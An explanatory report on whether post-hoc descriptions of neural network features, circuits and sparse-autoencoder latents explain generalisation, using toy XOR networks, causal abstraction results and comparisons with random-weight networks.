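# Do descriptions of a neural network's features explain why it generalises?

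## Feature descriptions, generalisation and three questions an explanation can answer

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Such networks can classify photographs, translate text and write computer code. Researchers who inspect a trained network often describe its parts as pattern detectors. For example, one part responds to edges, another to fur, and another to mentions of a particular city. A feature description is an account of this kind, written post hoc (after training), that names the input patterns to which the network's parts respond, layer by layer.

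Researchers can produce feature descriptions for almost any network, including untrained networks and networks that fail on new data. People often offer these descriptions as explanations of why a network generalises, meaning why it behaves correctly on inputs that were not in its training data. But if much the same description fits a network that generalises and one that doesn't, it is hard to see how it could explain why the first one generalises.

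### From one unit to a whole network

A feedforward network computes its output by passing the input through successive layers, with no loops. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$:

$$a = \phi(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

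The result, $a$, is the unit's activation. A common choice for $\phi$ is $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinearity, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) characterise a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. They point out that anyone running the system can record every weight and activation, and they argue that it is hard to understand because it is complex, not because it is opaque. Feature descriptions are one way of coping with this complexity, since they replace numbers with words.

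To describe a unit, a researcher usually collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, or uses an optimiser to synthesise such an image (a technique called feature visualisation), and looks for what those inputs have in common. If they all show drooping dogs' ears, the researcher labels the unit "floppy ear". With enough units labelled, the layers of an image classifier seem to progress from edges to textures, then to parts, then to whole objects. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in roughly this way, with edges in the early layers and more sophisticated shapes and object parts in the later ones.

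"This unit fires for floppy ears" is a stronger claim than the procedure supports. It suggests that the unit is active whenever floppy ears appear and inactive otherwise, whereas the top few images only show that very high activation tends to go with floppy ears. They leave open what the unit does at middling activation, and whether it misses some ears. The label also loses detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes, seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. (In image networks a "unit" is often a whole channel, meaning one detector that the network applies at every position in the picture.)

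The word "feature" is also ambiguous. In this report it means a property of the input that some part of the network responds to. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers also use it for parts of the network: single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activations, entries in a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. So "the network has a dog feature" can mean that some part of the network responds to dogs, or only that its inputs can contain dogs, and a writer can switch between these meanings without anybody noticing.

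Single neurons often make poor candidates for labels anyway, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes this "polysemanticity" to the limited number of neurons a model has for all the features it encodes. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular remedy. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, one with more entries than the layer has units. Given an activation vector $h$, the standard version computes a list of coefficients $z = \max(0, W_{\text{enc}}h + b)$ and a reconstruction $\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + c$, and its training minimises

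$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the right-hand term penalises every entry in use, so that most coefficients end up at zero. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and researchers usually give it a verbal label, as they would a neuron. Neither term measures whether the original network's answers are correct, so the autoencoder fits whatever activations it receives.

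A large dictionary can have millions of latents, far too many to label by hand, so language models label them. One model is given passages in which a latent is active and proposes a label. A model then uses the label to predict where the latent is active in other passages. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the latent's real activity. A high score means that the label is a good guide to when the latent is active, at least in text similar to the test passages. The score does not measure whether the network uses the latent.

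### What counts as generalising

A loss function assigns a number to how wrong an output is. The training loss is the average over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples that the training procedure never touched. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, split the test loss like this:

$$\text{test loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{generalisation gap}$$

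Most theory of generalisation is about bounding the gap, but the gap alone can be misleading. As Chatterjee and Zielinski observe, an untrained network with random weights should do equally badly on both sets, so its expected gap is zero. To do well on unseen inputs, a network needs both a small gap and a low training loss. It is puzzling that modern networks achieve both, because they have enough capacity to memorise their entire training sets, even when the labels are random.

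The formula also assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source. An out-of-distribution input differs in kind from the training data. For a classifier trained on daytime photographs, a night-time photograph or a pencil sketch is out-of-distribution, but a new daytime photograph is not. A small gap on daytime photographs does not guarantee a small gap on sketches. Test data from the same source can also leave a unit's label ambiguous. If every dog in the training set stands on grass, a unit that responds to dogs and a unit that responds to grass would look identical on such data. A researcher could label either of them "dog", and would need a different kind of image, such as a dog on a beach, to tell them apart.

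### Three questions

Someone who asks for an explanation of a network's success may want an answer to any of these:

- How does the network compute this output?
- Why is that computation right on inputs the network has not seen?
- Why did training arrive at it, and not at another solution that fits the same data?

A toy problem from Chatterjee and Zielinski is small enough for us to answer all three questions. The model is a single weighted sum of six inputs, and there are four training examples and one test example. Each of the first five inputs is nonzero in only one example, and the sixth always equals the correct answer. The first training example is $(1,0,0,0,0,1)$ with answer $1$, and the test example is $(0,0,0,0,-1,-1)$ with answer $-1$.

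The weights $(1,1,1,1,0,0)$ fit the training data perfectly by using each example's private input to look up its answer, but they give $0$ on the test example, which is wrong. The weights $(0,0,0,0,0,1)$ fit the training data just as well and get the test example right. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the average loss. Starting from zero, the shared weight grows four times as fast as each training example's private weight, because all four examples contribute to the shared weight's updates and only one contributes to each private weight's. Training therefore ends at $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8)$. These weights give $-0.8$ on the test example, which is much closer to the right answer than to the lookup table's $0$.

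The model computes its output as a sum that depends heavily on the sixth input. The output is nearly right on the unseen example because the sixth input matches the answer there too, which is a fact about the data and appears nowhere in the weights. Training arrived at this solution because the pushes from different examples add up when the examples have something in common. A feature description of the model ("it mostly detects the shared input") explains how the model computes its output. Combined with the fact about the data, it also goes a long way towards explaining why the answer is right. It doesn't explain why training arrived at this solution, because it contains nothing about the pushes.

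The same division holds for large networks, except that feature descriptions only partly answer even the question about computation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that feature visualisation shows what a network detects, but not how it combines these pieces into a decision or why it made that decision. The article therefore adds attribution, which in its simplest form estimates a unit's effect as its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation.

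A feature description can help explain why a network's computation is right. If a network relies on floppy ears to recognise Labradors, we have reason to expect it to succeed on new photographs, because the Labradors in them will also have floppy ears. But the description has to name a property that carries over to the new inputs and bears on the right answer, and someone has to check both. A feature description covers only the solution that training reached, and other solutions may have fitted the same data. Explaining why training reached this one requires the inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others.

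### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a panel of doctors asks a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He replies that opium contains a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors admit him to the profession. Philosophers have since used "dormitive virtue" for an explanation that only restates what it is supposed to explain.

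The joke makes the flaw in the answer seem more obvious than it is. In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, Taylor distinguishes several complaints. If having a dormitive virtue is just reliably causing sleep, the answer is circular. The seventeenth-century writer Joseph Glanvill made this complaint about the claim that fire burns in virtue of its heat, which he called "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is instead some further thing inside the opium, it is mysterious, because the only evidence for it is the sleep. Other critics regard the virtue as a placeholder for causal detail that nobody has supplied yet.

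Saying that a network recognises new dogs because it has a dog detector does not explain the generalisation if "dog detector" just means a unit that responds to dogs, including new ones. Splitting the detector into ears, snouts and fur is an improvement because it makes a claim about how the computation runs, but we still need to explain why each part generalises, such as why the ear unit responds to ears in new photographs. Labelling the units does not answer this. The explanation can end at units whose responses follow from their weights. For example, a unit with positive weights on the pixels to its left and negative weights on the pixels to its right will, by arithmetic, respond to a light-to-dark edge in any picture. A researcher who traces the connections all the way up from such units has a mechanism.

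Taylor also sees some merit in the dormitive virtue explanation. It points an investigator to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. It also works better as a comparison. Saying that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, is a fairly acceptable explanation. Labels on a network's units can be useful in both ways. They show where in the network to look, and they may identify a difference between one network and another, provided that the difference exists.

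### Three tests

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that philosophers of science distinguish mechanistic models from merely descriptive ones, which do not aim to capture a system's causal structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) turns this distinction into a procedure for networks. Researchers suggest which variables a network uses internally, work out what should happen if they are right, and check this by making changes inside the network. Explaining generalisation also requires a comparison between networks.

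*Does the description differ for a control network that does not generalise?* A control network resembles the one under study but lacks the property that needs explaining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis identified regions of the salmon's brain as predictive of the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends an equivalent check for neural networks, which is to run the same method on the same architecture with random weights. But a network with random weights also fails on the training data, so a difference between its description and the trained network's might reflect only that the trained network fits that data. A sharper comparison is with a network that has memorised randomly shuffled labels, because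 it fits its training data but fails on everything else.

*Does the description predict behaviour on inputs that nobody used to write it?* Several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well but give different predictions for new ones, a problem that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls underspecification. The description should predict what the network does, including its mistakes, because someone could predict the correct answers without it by assuming that the network works. For example, if a classifier relies on floppy ears, pasting them onto a cat should push the classifier's output towards "labrador". Auto-interpretability scores come close to this test, but they measure how well a description predicts the latent's activity, not the network's output.

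*Do interventions on the named part do what the name implies?* The most common intervention is ablation, which means switching off a unit or direction, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and seeing what changes in the output. If the label "dog" is accurate, ablating that unit should damage the recognition of dogs and have little effect on the recognition of trucks. Networks often contain redundant pathways that compensate for a missing part (the "hydra effect"), so an ablation that changes nothing does not prove that the part was unused. An ablation that works as predicted supports a claim about how the network computes its output, but does not by itself show why the network generalises, because ablating a unit that stores one memorised training example would also change the output as its label implies.

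## A small logic network that fits many descriptions

A researcher can describe any feedforward network as a series of pattern detectors, whatever its weights happen to be. To see why, take one unit and choose a threshold $t$. The unit's activation $a(x)$ exceeds the threshold for some inputs $x$ and not for others, so the unit marks out a set of inputs:

$$S = \{x : a(x) > t\}$$

Any set can have a name, even if the name is only a list of its members ("photographs 17, 402 and 3,311"). A unit in the next layer receives nothing except the activations below it, so its own set depends on theirs. If the layer below has $n$ units that are either on or off, they can produce at most $2^n$ patterns of activity. The higher unit is active for some of these patterns, and a researcher can spell out which ones using "and", "or" and "not". Carrying on to the top layer gives a complete account of the network,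 in which later detectors combine earlier ones. (Units with graded activations need several thresholds each, but the argument is otherwise the same.)

Nothing in this argument mentions training, or whether the network's answers are right. It applies equally to a network with random weights.

A description made of lists is useless, and nobody publishes one. Most sets of inputs have no short and exact name, because $N$ possible inputs form $2^N$ sets that a unit could mark out, far more than there are short English phrases. Finding a unit that was active for all photographs of dogs and no others would be a real discovery about that unit, but researchers rarely hold a name to that standard. They choose which units or directions to name, what to call them, which examples to look at, and how many exceptions to tolerate. With so much freedom, they will probably find a short name that fits some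 unit or direction, whether or not the network generalises.

These choices affect published results. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of a network's units and connections that produces some behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices made by the analyst and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

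### XOR with an irrelevant input

XOR ("exclusive or") is a function of two on/off inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Three step units can compute it, where a step unit outputs 1 if its sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise:

- $h_1 = 1$ if $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$
- $h_2 = 1$ if $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$
- output $= 1$ if $h_1 - h_2 > 0.5$

The unit $h_1$ is on when at least one input is on, so its natural name is "OR". The unit $h_2$ is on only when both inputs are on, so its natural name is "AND". The output is on when OR is on and AND is off, which is XOR. This description is hard to improve on as an account of how the network computes its answer.

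Now add a third input, $x_3$, which has no bearing on the right answer. Connect it to $h_1$ with weight $u$ and to $h_2$ with weight $v$, so that their sums become $x_1 + x_2 + ux_3$ and $x_1 + x_2 + vx_3$. Suppose that the training data contain only the four rows in which $x_3 = 0$. If $L$ is the training loss and $z_1$ is the sum inside $h_1$, the gradient for $u$ on each training row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1}\, x_3 = 0$$

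and the same holds for $v$. (Real training would replace the step with a smooth curve, because a step has no useful gradient, but the factor $x_3$ would still be zero.) Both weights therefore end training at whatever values they started with. The table compares network A, in which $u = v = 0$, with network B, in which $u = v = 1$.

| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | In training? | Right answer | A: $h_1, h_2$ | A: output | B: $h_1, h_2$ | B: output |
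|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | yes | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0, 1, 1 | no | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 0, 1 | no | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 1, 1 | no | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

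Network A gets all four unseen rows right and network B gets one. On the training rows, the hidden units in A respond exactly as those in B do, so anyone who names them from those responses will call them OR and AND in both networks. Switching off $h_2$ on the training rows makes both networks output 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both on, as the label "AND" predicts. So the labels pass this ablation test, but they don't distinguish a network that generalises from one that doesn't.

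Reading the weights does distinguish them. Network A's hidden units depend on how many of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, while network B's depend on how many of all three inputs are on. So network B computes "exactly one of the three inputs is on", which agrees with XOR whenever $x_3 = 0$. This is a sensible rule, and if it had been the intended task, network B would have got all four unseen rows right and network A only one. The training rows fit both tasks, so even with a flawless description of either network, we would still need to know which task was intended to judge whether its answers on the unseen rows are right.

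Testing the units on rows with $x_3 = 1$ would also have exposed the difference, which is easy with three inputs. But an image classifier has far too many possible inputs to test, and researchers may not know which property corresponds to $x_3$. Even someone who checked all eight rows could keep the old labels for network B, because its $h_1$ matches "OR" on seven rows and its $h_2$ matches "AND" on six. Those error rates may seem tolerable for a label, but the network is wrong on three-quarters of the unseen rows.

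The inequalities imply that the trained network gets every unseen row right exactly when $u$ and $v$ are both greater than $-0.5$ and no greater than $0.5$. A training run that starts with small enough weights therefore generalises. A run with weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks weights, would also generalise eventually, because nothing in the data would stop $u$ and $v$ from shrinking towards zero. These facts about the starting weights and the training method explain why one run ends at network A and another at network B, so a fuller explanation would need them in addition to the labels "OR" and "AND".

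### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Someone chose most of the weights in that example by hand, so its explanation was known from the start. When training sets the weights, researchers have to search for an explanation, and they usually talk as if there were only one ("the circuit" for a task). In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough for a computer to try a very large share of the candidate explanations. Their first example was a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each.

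They followed two strategies that are common in the field. In the circuit-first strategy, they look for a circuit that computes XOR perfectly with everything else deleted, then assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in it. An assignment passes if it is consistent, meaning that each gate's value calculated from the gates below it always matches the value read from the unit's activation. In the algorithm-first strategy, they start from a logical formula for XOR and look for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. A match passes if overwriting those units always changes the output as the formula predicts.

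In this network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of about 536 consistent gate assignments each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to locate them in the network, with perfect matches for both. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of explanations, excluding networks where the search found none, rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match. The circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search skipped the denser circuits and never assigned one gate to several units.

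The raw counts exaggerate the disagreement, though. In another of their XOR networks, four of 56 candidate formulas had perfect matches. Two of these are "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none". They match the same units and differ only in which activations count as "on", so they hardly seem like rival algorithms.

Other disagreements are more serious. In the same network, one unit can be described as "not both" with a threshold of $-0.003$ and as "neither" with a threshold of $0.321$. Both names work because the unit's activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. A more natural description is that the unit tracks how many inputs are on. It has two logical names because the describer chose to use on/off names and then chose where to put the threshold.

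Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after about four functions. Training with noisy inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of circuit-first explanations from 107,000 to 285,000. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks that computed a logic function by chance.

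It isn't clear how far this applies to large networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines pretrained language models from three families, testing every subset of a given group of neurons. Alternative circuits are common for questions the model answers with low confidence, and less common when its confidence is high.

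Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of several equivalent explanations they get. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. XOR has only four noiseless inputs, and training covered them all, so the thousands of explanations all give the same answers. The choice matters when explanations give the same answers on the inputs used to find them but different answers elsewhere. For example, "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$" and "exactly one of the three inputs" fit the same training rows, but anyone who picks the wrong one will mispredict three of the four unseen rows.

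### Mapping any network onto any algorithm

The suspicion that such descriptions come too easily is older than deep learning. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton (a simple kind of abstract computer). To show this, he listed the states that the object passes through and labelled them with the steps of the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a reply by the philosopher David Chalmers, who required the object to have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same way. The rock's labels don't meet this requirement, because they don't specify what would have happened if one of its states had been different.

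Causal abstraction makes this reply precise. A network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables so that intervening on the states and intervening on the variables have matching effects. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the algorithm checks whether $x_1 = x_2$, checks whether $x_3 = x_4$, and answers yes if both checks give the same result. The corresponding network has two units that compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These values are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so together the units represent the algorithm's first check.

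To test this translation, a researcher runs the network on one input (the source), records the two activations, and uses them to replace the same two activations in a run on another input (the base). The output should match the algorithm's when the result of its first check is swapped in the same way. For example, if both checks succeed for the base and the first check fails for the source, the answer should flip from yes to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of swaps that give the correct output. The algorithm-first strategy of Méloux and colleagues required a perfect score.

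In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore fit an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function (usually a rotation) that re-expresses a layer's activations $h$ in new coordinates, and use some of these coordinates to represent the algorithm's variables. To perform a swap, they compute $\phi(h)$ for both inputs, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, apply $\phi^{-1}$ to get back to ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network.

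Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, there is a map that aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for its task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
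- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The last assumption means that the algorithm and the network must give the same answers when nobody intervenes. A network that computes XOR therefore can't be described as computing AND, but the theorem doesn't limit which algorithm for XOR it can be described as using.

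The proof relies on the map $\phi$ and requires little of the network beyond being able to produce every output. Since different inputs never share the same activations, $\phi$ can encode the identity of the whole input in each of its new coordinates. A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs, and where the mixture never occurs in normal running, the researcher is free to choose where $\phi^{-1}$ sends it. The proof sends it to activations from which the network produces the output that the algorithm requires. As Sutter and colleagues say, this is an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

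Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that learning such a map is often feasible. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm has a single internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learn the task, but a flexible nonlinear map reached perfect or near-perfect interchange accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The theorem does not cover the models with random weights, since they don't solve the task. They can still score highly because the measure counts runs with a swap, in which the map changes the activations before the network finishes.

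The 410-million-parameter model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, so its score did not show whether the model had learned anything. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

### What would justify limiting the maps?

That contrast suggests the reply that only simple maps should be allowed. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and the restriction works well in another experiment by Sutter and colleagues. They trained networks to solve a task using one of two logically equivalent algorithms, one of the form "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and the other of the form "Q and (P or R)". With linear maps, the algorithm the network used got a perfect score and the other got about 0.75 or 0.65, depending on which one the network used. With nonlinear maps, both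 got nearly perfect scores.

So limiting the map can make a description informative again. But the researchers had trained these networks to store the algorithm's variables in particular neurons, so they knew in advance that a simple map would be enough. Nobody knows this about an ordinary network. One possible justification for using a simple map is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store information along directions in a layer's activations. However, there is evidence that some concepts don't fit the hypothesis, and Sutter and colleagues note that a method that assumes it is poorly suited to testing it. Another option is to trade accuracy against simplicity, but researchers who trained small classifiers (probes) to read information out of networks argued for years about how complex a probe should be, without settling the question.

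Linearity may not be a strict enough limit. A change of coordinates can turn a variable that has no effect on the output into a cause of it. In an example circuit from Geiger and colleagues, $D_1$ records whether $x_1 = x_2$, while $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$, and nothing depends on $D_1$. The same circuit can also be described using $D_1$ and a new variable that equals 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. In these coordinates, the circuit is the two-step algorithm from before, and $D_1$ helps to determine the answer. This is because changing $D_1$ while holding the new variable fixed also changes $D_2$, which the output copies.

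In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that something similar can happen with rotations. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine ($-1$) or feminine ($+1$). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose its value is $-0.5$ for singular subjects, and the verb becomes plural when the value is above zero. "The man" then has coordinates $(-1, -0.5)$ and "the woman" has $(1, -0.5)$.

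If a researcher chooses the diagonal between these two axes as the "feature" and copies its value from "the woman" to "the man", the result is $(0, 0.5)$, and the verb becomes plural. The diagonal has carried a signal from the idle neuron to the direction that controls the verb, so the model falsely appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper reports finding such features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

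A better justification for a map may be that it works on inputs it wasn't fitted to. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction, and an experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this. Sutter and colleagues fitted the maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with entirely different names. They could then no longer align the algorithm with the random model, even with complex maps. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably high. Testing on new names therefore separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, without any rule about which maps to allow.

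Testing on new inputs will not expose every bad description. The idle neuron would also record the gender of new nouns, so the diagonal would still work. Running the model without intervening does expose this bad description, because the model still follows "the woman next to the counter" with "is". The choice of new inputs also matters. In the main experiments on Pythia, the test sentences were already new, but the random models passed because the names in those sentences were familiar.

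## Networks with random weights

Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm with language models that had random weights, but not when the test sentences used unfamiliar names. Researchers have run similar checks on most of the popular tools for describing networks, and the tools often produce findings even for a network that has learned nothing.

An early example concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the outline may come from the photograph itself, so it doesn't show that the classifier has learned about birds.

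### Reading sentiment from a random network

Probes (small classifiers that read information out of activations) have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, a language model, with all of its weights randomised. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages (the directions in which they vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

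One explanation is that a random network still gives every word its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence carries information about which words the sentence contains. Words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews, and a probe can learn to detect their vectors. In that case the probe has learned about sentiment from its labelled examples, which doesn't require the network to have learned anything.

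The paper proposes a hypothesis test to catch such cases. The researcher computes a statistic $T$ for the trained network, such as the probe's accuracy, then makes $B$ random copies of the network and repeats the whole analysis on each. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

In the paper's experiments $B$ is 20, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. A layer of the trained network therefore has to do better than all 20 copies to pass at the usual 5% level.

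On sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies, though the later layers showed an upward trend. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the copies. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160m, one of the Pythia language models from the previous section, had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Here the copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words when they enter the network, and only the layers above were random. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but probes on the final layers of the trained model still did clearly better than those on the copies.

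The test therefore rejects some findings and keeps others. The sentiment result shows that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT has learned about sentiment, though BERT may still have done so. The paper calls the test a very low bar, and many networks that had merely memorised their training data would also pass it.

### Labels for latents in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders differ from probes in that nobody tells them what to look for. It would be reasonable to expect them to find little of interest in a random network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on activations from layers throughout each model, using five versions of it:

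- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at "step 0", with the weights it had before any training;
- a re-randomised model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the entries of every trained weight matrix;
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained layers but receives a fresh random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs (a token is a word or a piece of one).

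Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and could use 32 of them at a time. Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 wrote a label for each one. They then scored the labels by fuzzing. They gave the language model passages with some tokens marked. In some passages the latent is active on the marked tokens, and in others it is not. The model judges which passages are marked correctly, using only the label. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

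In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructed the activations showed broadly the same pattern. The random versions of the smallest models had relatively low scores, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Autoencoders trained on ten times as much text gave similar results in the models that Heap and colleagues rechecked, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the similarity.

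The noise control is the only one of the four comparison versions with trained layers, and the only one that fails. Its input has no consistent relation to the text, so a label written in terms of words can't predict when its latents are active. The random versions receive ordinary text, and their latents are easy to label. The fuzzing score therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the activations follow the text, and much less on whether the network has learned anything from it.

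The score isn't very sensitive to the quality of the autoencoder either. For Pythia-1b, Heap and colleagues also trained much cruder autoencoders, with only twice as many latents as the layer had dimensions and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse, but their labels scored about the same.

### Single words and broader concepts

The trained and random models did differ in a way that the average score missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

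$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

This entropy is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and grows as the latent responds to more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth. Consistent with the rise in trained models, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that, across 3.5 million latents from five models, those that respond to a single vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in the first layer.

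In Pythia-6.9b at step 0, a latent in layer 12 is most active on "trainers", in passages about tennis coaches, equipment for practising tasks, and running shoes. In a re-randomised version of the model, a latent in layer 20 is most active on "Stark", in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions (a company) and Tony Stark (the superhero). The labelling model described this latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In the trained model, by contrast, a latent in layer 8 responds to "Development" in passages that are all about economic development.

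A handful of examples can't show what is typical, but the scores of individual latents support the same conclusion. In the random versions, latents that responded to many different tokens generally had labels that scored poorly. In the trained model, some latents that responded to many different tokens still had accurate labels, which suggests that those tokens had something in common. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders can find learned features in trained models. They criticise the average score because it is much the same when there are no such features to find.

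### Why random networks have latents that people can name

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may already be in the text. Any given word is absent from most passages, so text is sparse in roughly the way that an autoencoder requires. Suppose that an activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set, plus some noise:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. If a layer multiplies $x$ by a random matrix $W$, the result is

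$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but the sparse list $z$ is unchanged, so an autoencoder trained on $Wx$ has the same list to find. Real networks also contain nonlinearities, but Heap and colleagues plotted a small example in which the structure remained after those too.

They also suggest that random networks create sparsity of their own. They compared artificial data built from sparse features with Gaussian noise. Autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to describe the structured data than the noise, but most of this difference disappeared after both datasets had passed through a random two-layer network. Pretrained word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. Heap and colleagues found some support for both suggestions and left open which matters more in transformers.

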